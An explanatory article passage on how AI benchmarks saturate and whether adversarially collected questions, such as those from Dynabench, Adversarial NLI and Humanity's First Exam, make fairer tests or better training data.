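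Scores on two of those harder tests have risen quickly. One is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. That rise took about 14 months, similar to the time models took to reach human level on GLUE, where they started at 70 and had only 17.1 points to gain.

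Humanity's Last Exam covers many academic subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) reported a best score of 8%. Understanding AI starts from a later model's score of 13.4%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. People cite these results because they are striking, so the results have the same selection problem as the six curves of 2021.

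Neither test could be added to the 2021 chart in its current form, because neither seems to have an established human baseline. Stanford HAI's report covers both tests but leaves them out of its chart comparing AI with human performance. Human data are scarce for benchmarks in general, and *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* calls for standard baselines across levels of difficulty.

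It isn't clear whose score should count as the human baseline for Humanity's Last Exam. A different specialist for each question might score very high, and the best models could still be below that baseline. One person answering the whole exam might score less than the 8% that a model scored in January 2025. In that case the curve would start at plus one, already above the human baseline.

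## Did collecting questions that fool the models solve the problem?

Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are attempts to delay saturation by asking very hard questions. Kiela and colleagues instead responded to the saturation in their chart by proposing that people keep writing new questions to fool the best model available, so the test would get harder as the models improved. This method is called adversarial data collection, and Dynabench was a website for doing it. Its makers hoped that the questions would make better tests and better training material, and later studies examined both hopes.

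### How Dynabench worked

In the 2020 launch post, Meta AI explained the procedure with a restaurant review. The task was sentiment analysis, judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

1. A person writes an example to fool the "model in the loop", the one currently under attack. Here it is a glowing review that calls the tacos "to die for" and complains that "it stinks" not to be able to go back soon.
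2. The model answers at once, and the writer sees how probable it considered each label. Death and stinking usually belong in bad reviews, so the model may call this one negative. If it does, the writer has succeeded.
3. Other people check the examples that fooled the model. Without this step, a writer's own labelling mistake would count as the model's error.
4. The researchers release the examples, and developers use them to train better models.
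5. When new models can handle most of the examples that fooled the old ones, a stronger model goes into the loop and the next round begins.

The score is the validated model error rate, which is the number of model errors that other people have confirmed divided by the total number of examples collected. Meta AI compared a static benchmark to an exam that a student can pass by memorising facts, and Dynabench to an oral exam with unexpected questions.

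### The two datasets it grew from

Dynabench's first two tasks started from existing datasets. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) covered natural language inference, where a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The paper had already made a version of the argument behind the saturation figure, with slightly different numbers: about 15 years to reach near-human performance on MNIST and seven to beat people on ImageNet.

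The writers received a passage and a target label, and had up to five tries at fooling the model in the first round and up to ten in later rounds. One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A writer wrote the statement "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage, but the model labeled it as following from the passage. An error normally counted only if two other people agreed with the writer's label. If those two disagreed with each other, a third person broke the tie.

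Nie and colleagues ran three rounds of question collection, the first against BERT and the others against RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. The confirmed error rate fell from 18.33% in the first round to 8.07% in the second. It rose slightly to 8.60% in the third, which used more varied passages, but fell to 6.92% on Wikipedia passages alone. The finished test was still very hard for the models of the time. The best scored 55.1%, while guessing would score 33%.

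Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, did the same for SQuAD-style reading questions. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three models, keeping only those that fooled the model: first an older system called BiDAF, then BERT, then RoBERTa. Writers fooled BiDAF 59.4% of the time and RoBERTa 44.0% of the time. The questions written against stronger models were also harder for people, whose F1 scores fell from 78.5 on the BiDAF set to 73.7 on the RoBERTa set.

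### The 2021 results

Kiela and colleagues reported these figures for Dynabench's first four tasks:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues took the high error rates as a clear demonstration that language processing was "far from solved". But as they warned, we can't tell from the rates which task was hardest for models, because the writing interfaces and the models in the loop differed between tasks. The writers also differed, and a skilled writer facing a weak model will produce a high error rate on any task. Trained analysts, who received support and feedback throughout, wrote the hate speech examples, while crowdworkers wrote the earlier rounds of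 inference and question answering.

Two of the rates also don't fit the number of examples listed beside them. The inference task includes the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, which contain 169,265 examples and have a confirmed error rate of 9.52%. Even if all of the roughly 1,000 newer examples were errors, the overall rate would be about 10%. The question-answering task includes the 36,000 questions from *Beat the AI*, all of which had fooled a model. Its rate should therefore be close to 100%, or below 18% if only questions that other people had checked count as errors. Kiela and colleagues may have calculated both rates from the newest round alone, but they don't say so.

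### Are the questions a fair test?

People trying to fool a model may write questthat nobody would normally ask. Kiela and colleagues called this "a real risk". Their main remedy was to combine adversarial questions with ordinary ones, preferably from natural sources. For sentiment analysis, they also gave some workers a sentence from a real review to edit, which produced more varied language than asking for a new sentence. They defended the focus on difficult cases by arguing that a system in critical use has to handle the worst case as well as the average one.

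A more damaging objection is that the test depends on which model the question writers were trying to fool. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that collecting examples that current models get wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 ordinary questions correctly and have no mistakes in common. On a test of only the first model's ten mistakes, the first model scores zero and the second scores 100%, although neither is better. Developers could therefore rank higher by building models that make different mistakes instead of fewer. The test can also leave out skills that the target model has already mastered, so a later model could lack those skills without scoring lower.

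Bowman and Dahl ran no experiment, but the results from Adversarial NLI fit their argument. After training on the first round's data, RoBERTa scored 19.3% on the second-round test, whose questions had been written to fool RoBERTa. BERT scored 32.6% after similar training, which is no better than guessing but well above RoBERTa's score. On a standard inference test, RoBERTa was clearly stronger, with 90.9% against BERT's 86.3%.

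Kiela and colleagues replied that the loop could include several different kinds of model, and they had put two in the fourth round of the inference task. This should make the questions less specific to one model. But the questions may still be unfair to models that don't exist yet, and the researchers conceded that this criticism was "very valid".

The most detailed test of this problem comes from Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They mostly studied a cheaper, automatic method, which deletes the questions that a chosen model finds easy from an existing test. They repeated this with 18 models on four datasets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on one of the full inference tests, but none scored above 45% on the questions left after filtering with the strongest model. Changing the model used as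 the filter changed the ranking and could change which model came first. The remaining questions also included an unusually large share of those on which human labellers had disagreed.

Smaller experiments on Adversarial NLI and the *Beat the AI* questions gave similar results. The questions were harder for every model, and there were signs that they were hardest for the model they had been written to fool. Phang and colleagues were more cautious about these results because few such datasets existed.

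Bowman and Dahl preferred to repair static benchmarks with better questions, more careful labels, measures of social bias and much larger tests. They pointed out that improving from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as improving from 80% to 81%, but takes about a hundred times as many questions to detect reliably. Tests that large would also be expensive. They still saw a place for occasional adversarial competitions alongside ordinary tests.

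### Do the questions train better models?

Dynabench was also meant to produce training data, and early evidence was encouraging. Nie and colleagues found that adding their examples to a model's training set slightly improved its scores on ordinary inference tests.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a study run on the Dynabench interface. The researchers randomly assigned 741 question writers to fool the model BERT, to fool the model ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. All the writers received the same base pay and worked from the same pool of passages, and those facing a model earned a bonus for each question that fooled it. Together they wrote more than 150,000 questions. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions.

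Training on adversarial questions generally helped models on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa gained roughly 6 to 10 points on the *Beat the AI* sets when it trained on questions that had fooled BERT. But BERT did significantly better on nine of 12 outside datasets when it trained on ordinary questions instead of adversarial ones, and by more than 10 points on six. Models also tended to learn more from a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions than from only those that had fooled the model, which were the ones that earned writers a bonus.

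The study covered a single round, but Dynabench's makers expected the benefits to build up over many rounds. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, therefore ran 20 rounds on a deliberately small inference task with ten passages. One group of crowdworkers wrote statements without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements. For the final test, researchers wrote separate questions without using a model, so that the test's design wouldn't favour adversarial training.

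Training on ordinary data worked best over the first four rounds. By the twentieth, training on statements written to fool a regularly updated model led to 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data. The resulting model scored 84.4%, compared with about 79% for ordinary data (inferred from the error reduction) and 93.2% for people. The adversarial statements were more varied and contained fewer of the accidental patterns that models exploit, but each cost about twice as much to collect. On outside datasets, all the trained models performed about the same.

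Wallace and colleagues' results suggest that one round of collecting questions was not enough to test the method, at least on a narrow task. But neither their study nor Kaushik and colleagues' found the broad improvement on unfamiliar questions that would have made the method an obvious choice for training. Dynabench's hate speech project had more success. Its final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's makers had tried.

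### Could the process saturate?

Meta AI's launch post said that the process "cannot saturate". Nie and colleagues had made a more careful claim, that if Adversarial NLI saturated quickly, researchers could always collect another round. Each round can saturate, because it becomes a static benchmark once it is released.

Models have also improved quickly on other tests built from questions that earlier models got wrong. HellaSwag used models to filter out easy questions in 2019, but later models had nearly solved it by 2023. Humanity's Last Exam excluded any question that a leading model could answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). This filtering produced low early scores, including 2.7% for GPT-4o, but later models' scores rose quickly.

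Adding new rounds avoids this only while people can still find mistakes at a reasonable cost. In Adversarial NLI, the average tries per passage rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the later ones. Kiela and colleagues estimated that an Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary inference datasets. They expected costs to rise as models improved, but said the extra money could be "a bargain" if the benchmarks lasted longer. Akhtar and colleagues also think dynamic collection may slow saturation. But someone has to keep paying for it and running the platform, which the benchmarking consortium MLCommons took over in 2022.

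Human ability also limits this method. As the models in *Beat the AI* improved, the share of checked questions that at least one of three other people could answer fell from 88% to 83%. If this continues, more of the questions that fool a model will be ones that people can't answer or don't agree on. The writers would then run out of valid questions while the model still made mistakes.

Progress can also stall for mathematical reasons. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt proved that models improve at first under this kind of procedure but can stop improving after three rounds. One of their proofs covers successive models combined by majority vote. Suppose three models each get 100 questions wrong, including ten that all three miss. The vote corrects the mistakes that only one model makes, but it still gets the ten shared questions wrong. The theorem shows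 only that progress can stall this early. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, it continued well past the third round and levelled off towards the twentieth.

Even if the rounds never run out, their scores are hard to compare. A 10% error rate against a weak model doesn't mean the same thing as 10% against a strong one. A chart like the 2021 figure needs a fixed test. Kiela and colleagues answered that machine translation researchers already cope with new test sets every year. They recommended testing models on the latest round, every past round, and good static tests. They also planned to have developers upload their models so the platform could run old models on new questions. This would allow comparisons, but only for models that someone had kept in working order.

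### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues revived the idea of building a test from models' mistakes, but they wanted questions that are easy for people. They started with social media posts about chatbots failing at simple tasks, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers agreed that the failure would look absurd.

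The finished test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, so by the usual measure the test was nearly saturated on release. But when a model had to be right across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The stricter score is still useful to anyone who needs a system to work every time. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

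Humanity's First Exam is a static benchmark, and the choice of the five models influenced which questions it contains. But Google has also gone back to asking the public to find new failures. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the launch included a three-week contest, with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that the leading models still fail.
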